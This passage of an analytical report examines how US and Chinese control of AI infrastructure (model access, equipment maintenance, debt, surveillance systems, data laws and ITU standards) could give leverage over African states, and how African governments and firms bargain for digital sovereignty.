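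The developer's platform already had a router, which could send requests to different companies' models. But the developer had built the platform heavily around Anthropic's tools and never finished the work needed to switch smoothly. The router could reach other models, but they were not as good as Fable 5.

In Kenya, *Claude Users Face Service Disruptions as Anthropic Suspends Fable 5* (Ngugi, 2026) reported that users were getting empty results and suggested that the withdrawal had probably contributed. That link is a guess, because Anthropic kept all its other models running. None of these accounts names an African ministry, bank or clinic whose working service stopped.

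Vota writes that African ministries, start-ups and clinics were "beginning to build on" the service. Abdillahi argues more convincingly that few institutions anywhere had come to depend on these two models, since Fable 5 had been public for only days. An order from Commerce covering all of Anthropic's models would have done far more damage, because the developer in Cape Town would have had no Opus 4.8 to go back to and every application built only on Anthropic's service would have stopped.

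African organisations probably had little access to Mythos to lose. Capitec, South Africa's largest retail bank by customer numbers, applied in April for early access to the first version, but most of the country's banks were outside the programme, TechCentral reported. On 2 June Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced places for about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, without naming them. A Financial Times list of countries, cited in Capital Brief's *Anthropic expands Mythos to 200 organisations, Australia among new partners*, includes no African country, though it may be incomplete.

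#### Was it leverage?

The withdrawal showed that Washington could cut off African users, but Washington did not use that power to demand anything of African governments. Close allies also lost access, reportedly including Britain's AI Security Institute, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic AI restrictions reignite debate over AI sovereignty*. According to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*, the government plausibly wanted to block Fable 5 for Americans as well and used export controls because they were available.

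Within three weeks, the order won the government concessions from Anthropic. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a letter that he had lifted the restrictions after the company agreed to detect and address security problems proactively, according to the German broadcaster DW, which cited a Reuters report. Anthropic also promised to give officials expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards. African customers had no part in the dispute but were harmed as a side effect.

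The episode makes a later threat more believable because a similar order can be issued quickly. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). However, the White House described the bans as "a last resort", according to the American think tank CEPA.

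The order also did considerable harm to the American side. According to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026), it signaled to other countries that they should not build their future on American AI, at a time when the Commerce Department was trying to sell it to them. Within days, Nolan's *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (2026) reported a search abroad for alternatives. If 18 days without two new models could cause this reaction, deliberately cutting off a country to win a vote would probably cause a stronger one.

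Cutting off a single African country would be technically easier than carrying out the June order. AI companies already choose which countries to serve, so they would not have to check anyone's nationality. Washington would also spare its own citizens and most of the companies' customers. The main restraint on Washington would be the damage to trust in other countries.

Washington may have more leverage in granting access than in withdrawing it. On 26 June it allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again, while foreign partners waited. Anthropic said it was working with the government to expand access to the rest. An African bank that wants the best tool for finding weaknesses in its own software would then need approval in which Washington has a say. Officials could ask for something in return, and they would risk little by refusing access because the bank would lose nothing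 it already had.

The leverage a supplier gets from having a better model may not last long. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. A government that can wait a year, or buy a comparable model elsewhere, has little reason to change its policy to get access.

### Maintenance and arrears on the Chinese side

Chinese suppliers usually sell equipment to African governments, so they can't switch it off the way a model developer can end a subscription. Their opportunity for leverage comes from what the equipment needs after the sale, such as maintenance. Akwagyiram reports Washington's warning that Chinese technology could allow large-scale disruption of critical infrastructure, but describes no case in which Beijing withheld maintenance for political ends.

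A Chinese company could withhold spare parts, software updates or engineers. A data centre would usually keep working for a while, then become less reliable and less secure. The owner would have time to look for another contractor, which weakens the threat. At Konza, the staff shortage and the incomplete equipment list would slow that search. Remote access is a greater danger because a supplier with the passwords could act within minutes.

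Unpaid bills make it hard to tell whether a supplier suspended service for political reasons. Contractors of any nationality may stop work when a customer doesn't pay. A suspension would look political if the supplier's government asked for something other than payment, or if the supplier kept serving other customers who owed just as much. Without such evidence, a suspension shows only that the supplier was trying to collect a debt.

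China has restricted supplies in other disputes, as it did with gallium after the United States tightened its chip controls, so a Chinese threat is believable in principle. But a public threat to one African state's network would support the American warnings that China has spent years rejecting, and nearly every government on the continent uses Chinese equipment.

### Debt as a means of pressure

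The "debt-trap" argument holds that China lends countries more than they can repay so that it can take assets or win political concessions when they run into trouble. Its best-known example is Hambantota, a Sri Lankan port built with Chinese loans and leased to a Chinese state-owned company for 99 years in 2017. But the lender did not seize the port. The company paid about $1.1 billion for the lease, Sri Lanka used the money to strengthen its foreign-currency reserves, and it still owed the original loans.

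The loan contracts provide stronger evidence for the argument. In 2021 AidData and several other research institutes analyzed 100 Chinese loan contracts with foreign governments. Contracts with China Development Bank, a state bank, treated a break in diplomatic relations with China as a default, which would let the bank demand early repayment. Many contracts also had confidentiality clauses, and some required borrowers to keep money in special accounts. These clauses give Chinese lenders legal ways to pressure borrowers, but they do not show that lenders have done so.

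China Eximbank could have hurt Kenya's budget by refusing to ease payments on the country's railway loans. But a Kenyan default would also have hurt the bank, far more than losing one customer would hurt a cloud company. The relief the bank granted is what a lender would offer if it mainly wanted its money back.

The debt relief could still give China influence, because leverage can also come from offering a gain. Only China Eximbank can ease the terms of its loans, so Chinese officials are in the strongest position while a borrower is asking for new terms. They have less to threaten with in ordinary years, because new lending has fallen so far that a refusal to lend more would hardly affect Kenya.

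If Beijing ever used Kenya's debts to influence the country's AI policy, nearly all of the pressure would come from loans for railways and other large works. Data centres would add little, because the Konza loan is a tiny part of what Kenya owes.

### Models that nobody can recall

A downloaded open-weight model runs without any contact with its developer, so, as Vota points out, there is no kill switch. Many of Alibaba's Qwen models also come with a standard licence that grants perpetual, irrevocable copyright permission. Alibaba could publish its next model on stricter terms, but it can't withdraw that permission for copies people already have.

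The United States has struggled before to control software that anyone can copy. In the 1990s it treated strong encryption as a weapon, and American companies sold weaker versions abroad. Abdillahi attributes the end of that policy to open-source alternatives, collective pressure from Europe and commercial demand. African states benefited from the change but had no part in negotiating it.

A user of an open-weight model still needs chips, and how many depends largely on the model's size. InkubaLM, a model for five African languages from the South African company Lelapa AI, has 400 million parameters. At two bytes each, they take up 0.8 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary phone. DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion parameters. Even at one byte each, they require nine Nvidia H100 chips, which hold 80 gigabytes apiece. Renting nine chips for a year at the African price of $13.55 an hour per chip would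 cost about $1.1 million.

Renting those chips from a foreign cloud brings back part of the exposure. Lelapa itself rents GPUs overseas, according to Vota. But the user can take the model elsewhere. Over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, moving R1's files would take about an hour and a half, compared with 93 days for the ministry's petabyte of data. The user would still need other GPUs to run the model on, and spare ones are hard to find in most African countries.

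Owning the chips is safer, but a government that buys GPUs today can run its model on them for only about five years before it has to buy more. By then, Nvidia's chips may require an American licence, and buying Huawei's could violate American export law.

Users of downloaded models also depend on others for skills and updates. A model has no information about events after its training, and engineers have to fix security flaws in the software around it. A ministry without such engineers may pay Huawei or an American company to run the model, and that company could then stop the service. Smaller models reduce this problem because a local company can run them on a few ordinary machines.

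Governments can also restrict what developers release next. Besides covering chips, the abandoned AI diffusion rule would have required licences to export the weights (the trained parameters) of the most advanced models, those trained with more than 10^26 calculations. It exempted no African country, as Brookings' *Is open-access AI the great safety equalizer for African countries* notes, but it did not cover published weights. A future rule could discourage American developers from publishing their best models, but it would not remove the copies already in Nairobi or Kampala.

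Vota writes that the user's risk shifts from losing "what you already depend on" to missing the next upgrade. A clinic that runs a downloaded model can still fall behind if new versions stop coming, but its patients can keep using the same service.

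## Security standards and technical rules

Governments that buy foreign AI infrastructure also have to write rules on which equipment is secure enough to buy, who may read the data and which technical formats the machines should use. Washington and Beijing both want these rules to match their own, and either could press for that with threats or offers. Suppliers can also shape the rules without pressure, because ministries tend to write requirements that their existing machines meet.

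### How equipment can shape rules

Security requirements for products and networks specify what a state or an operator may buy and how to test it. If a city with 2,000 Huawei cameras wants 500 more, its tender may require them to work with its current control-room software. Huawei can supply such cameras immediately, while a competitor must first pay engineers to connect its cameras to that software. The tender favours Huawei even if the Chinese government does not know about it. An American cloud company has the same advantage when a tender requires a security certificate that only American companies hold.

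Laws on data access and surveillance determine when officials may read messages, track phones or search camera footage. Equipment affects these laws by making surveillance cheap. A police force that owns a facial-recognition system has a reason to ask for a law that permits its use. But a government that wants to watch its opponents may pass the law first and then look for a supplier.

International technical standards describe how products should work, such as how a camera should record the features of a face, so that equipment from different companies is compatible. Companies and governments draft them in committees. A country that already runs Huawei equipment saves money if the international standard matches it, so its delegates may support a Chinese draft for that reason alone.

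An African rule can come to resemble a Chinese or American one without either government using leverage. Showing leverage would require evidence that the supplier's government had asked for the rule.

### Data from the African Union's headquarters

The best-known allegation of Chinese spying in Africa concerns the headquarters of the African Union (AU) in Addis Ababa. China paid for the $200 million building, which opened in 2012, and Huawei supplied most of its computer systems. In January 2018 the French newspaper Le Monde reported that the AU's servers had sent large amounts of data to Shanghai between midnight and 2 am every night for five years. A computer scientist at the AU had noticed the traffic in January 2017, according to New America's *What's the Deal with Huawei and This African Union Headquarters Hack?* (2019). The AU then bought new servers, turned down a Chinese offer to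 configure them and strengthened its encryption. Security experts also found listening devices in desks and walls, though Le Monde did not report who had planted them.

China's envoy to the AU, Kuang Weilin, called the spying report "preposterous and absurd", according to DW's *China calls AU spying report 'preposterous'* (2018). The AU's chairman denied knowing of any spying. Huawei later told the BBC that its technology was not the source of any leak, because the data-centre facilities it supplied could not store or transfer data. That is hard to reconcile with Huawei's statement on its own website that it had provided all the computing and storage in the AU's central data centre.

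A large leak almost certainly happened, since the Financial Times confirmed it from its own sources within days. The traffic to Shanghai points towards China but does not identify who received the data. Nobody has published evidence that Huawei took part. Le Monde wrote of backdoors, which are weaknesses that somebody created on purpose and knows how to use, but it offered no technical proof of any. Charles Clancy, a former researcher at the US National Security Agency, told Congress that the Chinese military could have broken in without Huawei's knowledge. British inspectors found in 2019 that Huawei's code was full of ordinary security flaws, which would have made that easier.

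British intelligence also spied on the AU's communications in 2009 and 2010, before the Chinese-funded building opened, Le Monde reported from documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden. In January 2020 the AU learned that hackers were taking footage from its security cameras. The suspected hackers were Bronze President, a group that allegedly operates from China, according to *African Union headquarters hack (2020)*, an entry in a legal database run by CCDCOE, a cyber-defence centre in Estonia. Any link to the earlier theft is unclear. The AU had bought new servers before the camera breach, so replacing equipment was not enough to keep spies out.

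The theft made the AU more careful. It refused Chinese help with its new servers, so it does not seem to have been adopting its supplier's security standards. But it kept the theft secret for a year, which the researcher Mailyn Fidler, quoted by New America, took as a sign that African leaders feared for their relationship with China. The AU also continued to do business with Huawei, and in May 2019 they signed a cooperation agreement that included cloud computing and AI.

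### Opposition politicians in Uganda and Zambia

In August 2019 the Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei employees had helped security services in Uganda and Zambia spy on opponents. Ugandan officers wanted to read the messages of Robert Kyagulanyi, an opposition politician and singer better known as Bobi Wine. After the officers tried spyware and failed, Huawei engineers got into his WhatsApp group within two days, and the authorities used what they learned to stop his rallies and arrest him and dozens of supporters. In Zambia, Huawei staff reportedly helped the government locate bloggers who had criticised the president, and police arrested the bloggers.

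Huawei rejected the allegations. The newspaper found no evidence that China's government or Huawei's managers in China had ordered or approved the work, or that any special feature of Huawei's equipment had made it possible. By the newspaper's account, African officials chose the targets and Huawei's employees worked as their technicians. This is a serious charge against the company, but it isn't evidence that Beijing used infrastructure to change how African states treat their citizens.

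### Safe-city systems

A "safe city" system connects street cameras, police radios and databases to a control room. Some include facial recognition software, which turns each face into a list of numbers and compares it with the faces on a watch list. Jili's *The Spread of Chinese Surveillance Tools in Africa* cites a count of 16 African countries using Chinese digital surveillance technology by 2020. Huawei usually sold the technology as part of a "smart city".

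Small Wars Journal's *The Digital Scramble for Africa* (2026), by a serving US Army officer, reports that China committed $20 million to a system of 600 to 800 cameras in Djibouti and that Uganda bought a camera system from Huawei for $126 million in 2019. It also describes a deal in which Zimbabwe would share its citizens' biometric data with the Chinese company CloudWalk, which could use the data to improve its software. The paper dates this deal to 2022, but the American researcher Steven Feldstein had already described the project to a US congressional commission in 2020. The data matter because facial-recognition software often makes more mistakes with darker-skinned faces when its training data contain few of them.

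Even accurate software can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a city's cameras scan 500,000 faces a day and wrongly match 0.1% of them to the watch list, and that 20 wanted people pass by, of whom the system recognises 18:

1. The system raises about 500 false alarms and 18 correct ones.
2. Only 18 of the 518 alarms, or about 3%, point to someone whom the police want.
3. If police arrest people on the strength of an alarm alone, nearly all of those they arrest will be the wrong people.

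Rules on what officers must check before an arrest matter at least as much as the choice of supplier. The benefits of police surveillance systems are uncertain. Huawei claimed that crime fell by 46% between 2014 and 2015 in the Kenyan areas its system covered. The American think tank CSIS found that Kenyan police figures showed a much smaller fall in Nairobi and a rise in Mombasa.

### Does Huawei equipment increase repression?

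The political scientists Erin Baggott Carter and Brett Carter tested whether Huawei projects that the Chinese government financed were associated with more digital repression, such as internet shutdowns, website blocking, media monitoring and arrests for online activity. They used AidData's records of roughly 150 of these projects in 64 countries, financed between 2000 and 2017.

Stanford CDDRL's *Huawei and Global Authoritarianism* found that Huawei projects were associated with more repression in autocracies but did not systematically increase it in democracies. Some democracies weakened by their elected leaders, such as India under Narendra Modi, did seem more likely to shut down the internet or monitor media, but they were unlikely to use Huawei's technology to block websites or arrest people.

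The result for autocracies may mean that the equipment made repression easier, or that governments already planning to tighten control were more likely to buy it. Suppose 20 of 40 autocracies will tighten control whatever they buy, and the other 20 will not. If 12 of the first group and 4 of the second choose Huawei, then 75% of Huawei's customers become more repressive, compared with 33% of the rest, even though the equipment had no effect. The Carters' statistical methods reduce this problem but cannot rule it out, because nobody can observe a government's plans.

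The data also probably omit some transfers, because many Huawei contracts contain confidentiality clauses. The records end before most African cities had facial recognition.

Some researchers see China as exporting its political model, while others emphasise local demand. Feldstein told the commission that Chinese surveillance tools go to both autocracies and democracies, which use them in different ways. In *The Impact of Chinese Tech Provision on Civil Liberties in Africa*, Gagliardone (2020) accepts that governments have abused Chinese platforms but argues that other fears about them rest on assumptions and ambiguities.

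Ethiopia's experience supports the argument that local demand drives the spread of surveillance technology. Human Rights Watch reported in 2014 that the Ethiopian government monitored phone calls through a system from the Chinese company ZTE and spied on opponents with European spyware. In 2023 researchers at Britain's Institute of Development Studies found that Nigeria, Ghana, Morocco, Malawi and Zambia together spent more than $1 billion a year on surveillance technology. The suppliers came from the United States, Britain, the European Union and Israel as well as China.

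A government that can choose among many suppliers could replace Huawei without giving up surveillance. A cheap package with a state loan may still lead the government to watch more people than it could otherwise afford to. Local demand and Chinese supply can both contribute to surveillance, which is consistent with the Carters' results.

### What each government can order its companies to do

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 is the legal basis for most warnings about Huawei. Under Article 7, "all organizations and citizens shall support, assist, and cooperate with national intelligence efforts". Article 10 allows intelligence agencies to work abroad as well as at home. Huawei has submitted legal opinions to American regulators arguing that Chinese law does not oblige it to put backdoors in its equipment. Critics reply that the wording hardly matters, because a Chinese company could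 not turn to an independent court to resist the security services.

The United States has a more explicit law on data held abroad. The CLOUD Act (Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act) of 2018 requires providers under American jurisdiction to hand over data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever they store it. The law grew out of Microsoft's refusal to give prosecutors emails stored in Ireland. To read the content of emails, investigators generally need a warrant, which requires a judge to find probable cause that the emails contain evidence of a crime.

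The CLOUD Act lets a provider challenge an order if the customer is a foreigner living abroad and disclosure might break the law of a country that has an agreement with the United States under the Act. By 2025 Britain and Australia had such agreements, but no African country did. A company holding Kenyan government records could still ask an American judge to consider Kenya's data protection law, though on weaker legal grounds.

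The CLOUD Act concerns criminal investigations. American intelligence agencies have used a different power, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, to collect the communications of foreigners abroad through American companies without a warrant for each person.

| Question | Chinese suppliers | American suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Can the home government demand an African customer's data? | Probably, though lawyers dispute how far the law reaches abroad | Yes, if the company controls the data |
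| Can the company contest the demand in an independent court? | Not in practice | Yes, though a secret court handles intelligence cases |
| Do leaked documents show intelligence agencies collecting data through the companies? | No public document shows this for an African customer | Yes, for foreigners in general |
| Does storing the data in Africa prevent it? | No | No |

Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013 described an NSA programme that collected records of phone calls in Kenya, and another in which the agency broke into Huawei's servers. The NSA wanted to learn about Huawei's links to the Chinese military and how to spy on people in other countries who used Huawei's equipment. An African ministry with a Huawei network may therefore be exposed to spying by American as well as Chinese intelligence.

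Bagwandeen writes that spying incidents involving the African Union and Kenya's government suggest Beijing could use Chinese companies to gain access, and that American agencies have also collected the data of millions of people, including Africans. The American system has clearer legal limits, and companies can contest orders in court. But these limits mainly protect Americans, so they reassure African governments much less.

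In June 2025 a senior lawyer at Microsoft's French subsidiary told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never reach the American authorities without France's consent. He added that this had never happened.

Encryption offers some protection against both the Chinese and American governments. If a ministry encrypts its records and keeps the keys on its own machines, a foreign company can hand over only unreadable files. This works well for archives and backups but less well for AI, because a model usually has to read unencrypted data. Special chips can shield the data during processing, but the ministry then has to trust the chipmaker.

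### Who writes standards at the ITU

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is the United Nations agency for telecommunications, with 194 member states. Companies can join too, but only states can vote. Committees called study groups draft its technical standards, known as Recommendations. A state or company proposes a text, the group revises it over a series of meetings, and members then usually have four weeks to comment on the final draft. Most technical texts pass without a formal vote by governments. A company that can pay engineers to attend for two years therefore has a large advantage over an African regulator that sends one official.

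ITU recommendations are voluntary until a government puts them into a law or a tender. Developing countries have practical reasons to adopt them. They can download the texts for free, the ITU trains their officials, and many of their regulators lack the specialists to write a national standard for video systems.

In December 2019 the Financial Times reported that ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom were proposing ITU standards for facial recognition, video monitoring, and city and vehicle surveillance. The newspaper noted that African, Middle Eastern and Asian states often adopt ITU standards as policy. Such a standard can specify which features a system should be able to record, so a government that copies it into a tender might buy more surveillance than it intended. The standard would also favour companies whose products already comply. Human rights groups objected that the ITU study groups included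 few people who would raise privacy concerns.

AI work has grown since then. ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026) counts more than 470 AI standards and related publications, finished or in preparation. Study Group 17 is working on security for AI agents, Study Group 20 on smart cities, and Study Group 21, which covers multimedia, has more than 150 AI-related Recommendations. Most of this work has little to do with politics and deals with matters such as managing networks and measuring speech quality.

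The United States used to support a role for the ITU in AI. It joined Canada and European governments in proposing the texts that became ITU's *Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2022), the organisation's main resolution on AI. In 2024 it proposed another resolution, on AI standards, with Canada and Australia in ITU's *Draft New Resolution [AUS/CAN/USA-AI]* (2024). Members adopted ITU's *Resolution 101 (New Delhi, 2024)* (2024) on the subject that year. China worked through its own region. APT's *Standardization activities of the ITU Telecommunication Standardization Sector*, a common Asia-Pacific proposal on AI safety and trustworthiness, had a lead contact at China Telecom and support from India, Malaysia and Iran.

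### The 2026 conference in Doha

The ITU's plenipotentiary conference, which sets its priorities every four years, met in Doha from 9 to 27 November 2026. According to CircleID's *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution*, Washington wanted Resolution 214 to refer to "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" and to prohibit ITU work supporting AI governance, regulation and ethics.

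African states proposed their own amendment to Resolution 214 through their regional body, the African Telecommunications Union (ATU). It was one of six, alongside those of the United States, Europe, Australia, the Arab states, and a group of China, India and Vietnam. CircleID describes all of them except the American one as modest. By the end of April, the ATU was considering about 65 draft proposals. AI and cybersecurity were among its 12 priority areas, according to ATU (2026). African governments thus negotiated as a bloc and did not simply adopt a text from either of their main suppliers, although a separate proposal does not show how they would have voted.

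The conference agreed to develop AI standards for security and interoperability and to build technical expertise in developing countries. CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* reports that 179 member states attended and 158 signed the Final Acts. *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (Gibson, 2026) describes the outcome as a consensus. It is unclear whether any part of the American amendment survived, because the ITU's closing announcement does not explain how members settled the disputed proposals and only authorised users can read the provisional Final Acts. Work on technical standards would probably have continued either way, since the American text targeted governance, regulation and ethics.

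### Trusted vendors and harmonised standards

American policy on secure technology depends largely on who made the technology. The exports program bars Chinese companies from its consortia, and a 2018 law forbids federal agencies to spend loans or grants on equipment from Huawei, ZTE and three other Chinese companies. These rules affect African projects that receive American funding. In 2021 the Development Finance Corporation offered up to $500 million to a Vodafone-led group that had won a telecoms licence in Ethiopia, on condition that none of it be spent on Huawei or ZTE equipment. The condition applied only to the loan and did not change Ethiopian law, and the state operator kept the network that the two Chinese companies had built.

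The functions of WAICO, the new AI organisation that China initiated, include harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source AI, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from RCC, a telecoms body of mostly post-Soviet states. Harmonisation excludes nobody in principle, but it could favour Chinese companies in practice, because a common standard based on the equipment that most members already use would often be based on Huawei's.

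WAICO's influence on standards is still mostly potential. It had 29 members in July 2026, equal to 15% of the ITU's membership, so it cannot set global standards alone. Its members could agree on a draft and then support it at the ITU, where African votes would also matter. The American approach is already in force but costs buyers more. The United States needed about $5 billion to help its own small operators replace Huawei and ZTE equipment. Nobody has offered African operators comparable help, even though Huawei supplied most of their 4G networks.

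### What African states have put into law

No African government appears to have banned Huawei from its networks or written the American list of excluded companies into its procurement law. Bagwandeen observes that African states have continued to trust Huawei while American allies have restricted it. No African government appears to have made a Chinese security standard compulsory for its data centres or adopted a WAICO standard, either.

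Senegal comes closest to following the Chinese model. Bagwandeen describes it as the first African country to replicate China's approach to data by requiring servers to be located in the country. There is no evidence that Beijing asked for this, and the requirement served Senegal's own wish to rely less on foreign hosts. Many states with no Chinese-built data centre also have data localisation laws.

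Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors political rights, suggested in 2018 that Chinese influence had affected legislation in other countries. It noted that Uganda and Tanzania had passed restrictive laws on online activity after Chinese companies and officials became more active there. The timing is weak evidence of this, because Uganda's government had already blocked social media during the 2016 election.

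Europe has had more influence on African data law than China or the United States, though European companies supply little of the continent's AI infrastructure. Kenya's 2019 data protection act, for example, draws heavily on the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. African companies that serve European customers benefit from rules similar to Europe's, and lawmakers could copy a complete text that already had a record of enforcement.

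Washington has also sought access to African data through agreements that fund clinics and medicines rather than data centres. In a health deal signed in December 2025, the United States promised Kenya up to $1.6 billion over five years and Kenya agreed to share health data. Within days Kenya's High Court suspended the transfer of personal medical records.

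## How African governments and firms bargain

African governments want foreign AI infrastructure without giving up control of it to suppliers or their governments. Officials usually call this digital sovereignty, meaning a state's practical control over the data, systems and rules on its territory. A few years ago African AI policy was mostly about ethics, digital literacy and help for start-ups, but when the continent's leaders met in Nairobi in May 2026, they discussed cloud infrastructure, sovereign data and regional computing, according to *Why African presidents are now racing on AI infrastructure* (Ndege, 2026).

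### Four meanings of digital sovereignty

Politicians use "sovereignty" to mean at least four things. The most common is data localisation, which means keeping records inside the country. The second is local ownership, which means that citizens, local companies or the state hold the shares. The third is operational control, which belongs to whoever has the passwords and the engineers. The fourth is freedom to change supplier, which is the hardest to see because it becomes clear only when a customer tries to leave.

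A government can keep its data in the country without controlling the data centre that holds it. Telecom Egypt, which the state controls, has a data-centre campus in Cairo called the Regional Data Hub. In 2025 the London-based investment firm Helios offered to buy 75% to 80% of the subsidiary that will own the campus, valuing the whole subsidiary at $230 million, according to Helios's law firm, Covington (2025). If a ministry rented space there to meet a legal requirement to keep its files in Egypt, it would still comply after the sale, but a foreign investor would decide prices, expansion and any later sale.

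| Arrangement | Data at home | Local ownership | Local operation | Easy to change supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's cloud regions in South Africa | Yes, if the customer chooses them | No | No | No |
| Konza data centre, Kenya | Yes | Yes, the state | Yes, but short of staff | Not quickly |
| Cairo campus after a sale to Helios | Yes | A minority share | Depends on the new owner | Fairly, for tenants with their own servers |
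| Open-weight model on a ministry's own computers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, apart from the chips |

Localisation is popular partly because a parliament can order it at little direct cost. The other three require money or skilled staff.

### The bargaining tools

African buyers' most common bargaining tool is to buy each layer of the AI stack from a different country. In 2026, for example, MTN, the continent's largest mobile operator, signed a memorandum with Huawei on networks that AI helps to run, according to Insight Ghana's *MTN expands Huawei partnership to deploy AI driven telecom networks in Africa*. It has an Emirati partner for new data centres. It has also signed a memorandum with the American company Seekr for software that customers would use to build and run AI models there, according to Data Centre Magazine's *MTN Partners With Seekr to Boost AI Across Africa*.

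Buying different layers from different suppliers lets MTN compare offers each time it buys. It also spreads the company's dependence among suppliers, but this protects MTN less than it seems to, because the layers depend on one another. Only a second supplier within a layer reduces the dependence. Suppose each of two suppliers has a 5% chance of cutting off service in a given year, independently of the other. If MTN needs both, the chance of losing at least one is almost 10%. If either can replace the other, the chance of losing both is 0.25%.

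When buying AI infrastructure, a ministry can insist on holding its own encryption keys, a complete list of equipment with serial numbers, training for its engineers, and a tested way of copying its data out. The equipment list at Konza, for example, was incomplete. Suppliers accept such terms most readily before the contract is signed, when ministries are often in a hurry.

Pooled demand would help small countries most. The owner of a $50,000 chip bought on commercial credit must charge $5.68 an hour if customers use it 30% of the time, as calculated earlier. If three countries each used the same chip 30% of the time, it would be in use 90% of the time and the price could fall to about $1.89. But two of the three would have to send their data across a border, which a strict localisation law forbids. Governments that insist on keeping all data at home give up much of the discount. Kenya met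 the same obstacle as a prospective host when Microsoft asked it to bring in its neighbours as customers for the stalled data centre at Olkaria.

Minerals are potentially the strongest bargaining tool, but so far the least used. The Democratic Republic of Congo mines most of the world's cobalt, and in 2025 it suspended exports and then set quotas, which showed that one African state can move a world market. However, cobalt is used mainly in batteries, and few other states have a comparable position. A government would also need its mining and ICT ministries to negotiate together. No African AI infrastructure deal described so far was paid for in minerals or mining rights.

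### South Africa's ownership rule

South Africa has the strictest ownership rule of these countries, and two American companies have responded to it differently. A company that wants an individual licence to run a communications network, or that uses radio spectrum, must be at least 30% owned by people from historically disadvantaged groups, mainly those whom apartheid excluded from the economy (Schutters, 2026, *Starlink still no closer to SA market access*). SpaceX, which owns the satellite internet service Starlink, has refused to give up 30% of its equity, TechCentral reported. Amazon's competing satellite service entered the country through a partnership with Herotel, a local internet provider.

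The rule has given an advantage to an American satellite company that was willing to share the business with a South African firm, rather than keeping American satellite companies out. This is roughly what a bargaining tool should do, but the rule has also left households that only Starlink would have reached still waiting for service.

The South African state hasn't taken a single position, though. In December 2025 the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, told the regulator, ICASA, to accept "equity equivalents", where a company invests in local development instead of selling shares. ICASA answered in May 2026 that this would require a change in the law (Mzekandaba, 2026, *ICASA signals policy limitations for Starlink's SA entry*). The chair of the responsible parliamentary committee backed the regulator the next day (Parliament of South Africa, 2026, *Communications Committee Chairperson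 Welcomes ICASA Decision to Uphold Electronic Communications Act*).

Malatsi argues that "inconsistency is in itself a barrier to the investment that our people need", and that the industry's empowerment codes already recognise more than one way to comply (Mawson, 2026, *Malatsi backs LEO operators as ICASA calls the shots*). Telkom, a South African operator with good reason to fear Starlink, partly agrees. It thinks the rules may have deterred investment but wants newcomers held to the same terms as everyone else (McLeod, 2026, *Telkom wants Icasa's BEE rules eased for everyone, Starlink included*).

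*Court bid could open the door to Starlink in South Africa* (McLeod, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the campaign group Sakeliga asked the high court to set aside ICASA's decision and let the regulator accept equity equivalents. *Icasa to fight Sakeliga's court bid over 30% ownership rule* (TechCentral, 2026) reports that ICASA will oppose the application. SpaceX has little reason to accept the current terms while a minister, a regulator, a committee and a court are still involved in the dispute, because it may get better terms by waiting.

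The rule also misses most AI infrastructure. It covers networks and spectrum, so it gave South Africa no say over who owns the Microsoft, Amazon and Google cloud regions on its territory. A national AI policy might have set conditions for those, but the government withdrew its draft in April 2026 over the invented citations. In her Atlantic Council article, Onyemenam treats the episode as a sign that the state lacks the capacity to set out a strategy. That may be too harsh a conclusion to draw from one bad document, but South Africa, despite its strong rule for telecoms companies, has no settled position on what to ask of an AI supplier.

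### Kenya between two suppliers

Kenya's government has dealt with both Huawei, at Konza, and Microsoft, at Olkaria. Only the Huawei project has been built, so Kenya is a test of how a government negotiates with one supplier when it already has infrastructure from the other.

Kenya negotiated fairly well. Ministries could keep their records at the Konza data centre, an imperfect fallback, so the Treasury could refuse Microsoft's demand for guaranteed payments. Oracle then went ahead in Nairobi without a state guarantee. Kenya's courts also helped, perhaps by accident. The High Court suspended medical data transfers under the American health deal, so Washington now needs more than a minister's signature to obtain that data.

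Kenya does not seem to have made Chinese and American companies bid against each other for the same contract, and a government gains much less from their rivalry when they don't. The Chinese loan for Konza required a Chinese contractor, so no American company could offer a lower price. The Chinese and American deals also came years apart and served different purposes.

### Computing under African control

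A third option for governments and banks is to buy computing from African companies, which answer to neither the American nor the Chinese government, but most of this capacity is still only planned.

| Project | Planned size | Announced money | Delivered by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cassava, Cape Town | 3,000 GPUs at first | Part of a $720 million plan for 12,000 GPUs in five countries | More than 2,000 GPUs, in full use |
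| Cassava, Johannesburg | Room for 20 MW | Not stated | Proposed |
| Vodafone, Cassava and Elsewedy, Egypt | 20 MW, later 200 MW | $200 million of foreign investment, later $1 billion | Agreement signed; no construction reported |
| Stratos Lab and partners, South Africa | More than 400 GPUs | Not stated | Announced in August |
| MTN, Lagos | 9 MW | $235 million | 4.5 MW, for $100 million |
| MTN and Emirati partner, Nigeria and South Africa | 150 MW at first | Not stated | Joint company formed |

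#### Cassava

Cassava has delivered more AI computing than any of the others, though late. It promised capacity in South Africa by June 2025 and began deploying it in March 2026 (Williams, 2026, *Vodafone, Cassava and Elsewedy sign $1bn deal for Egypt AI data centre*). The Cape Town site now has more than 2,000 GPUs, about a sixth of the 12,000 Cassava has promised.

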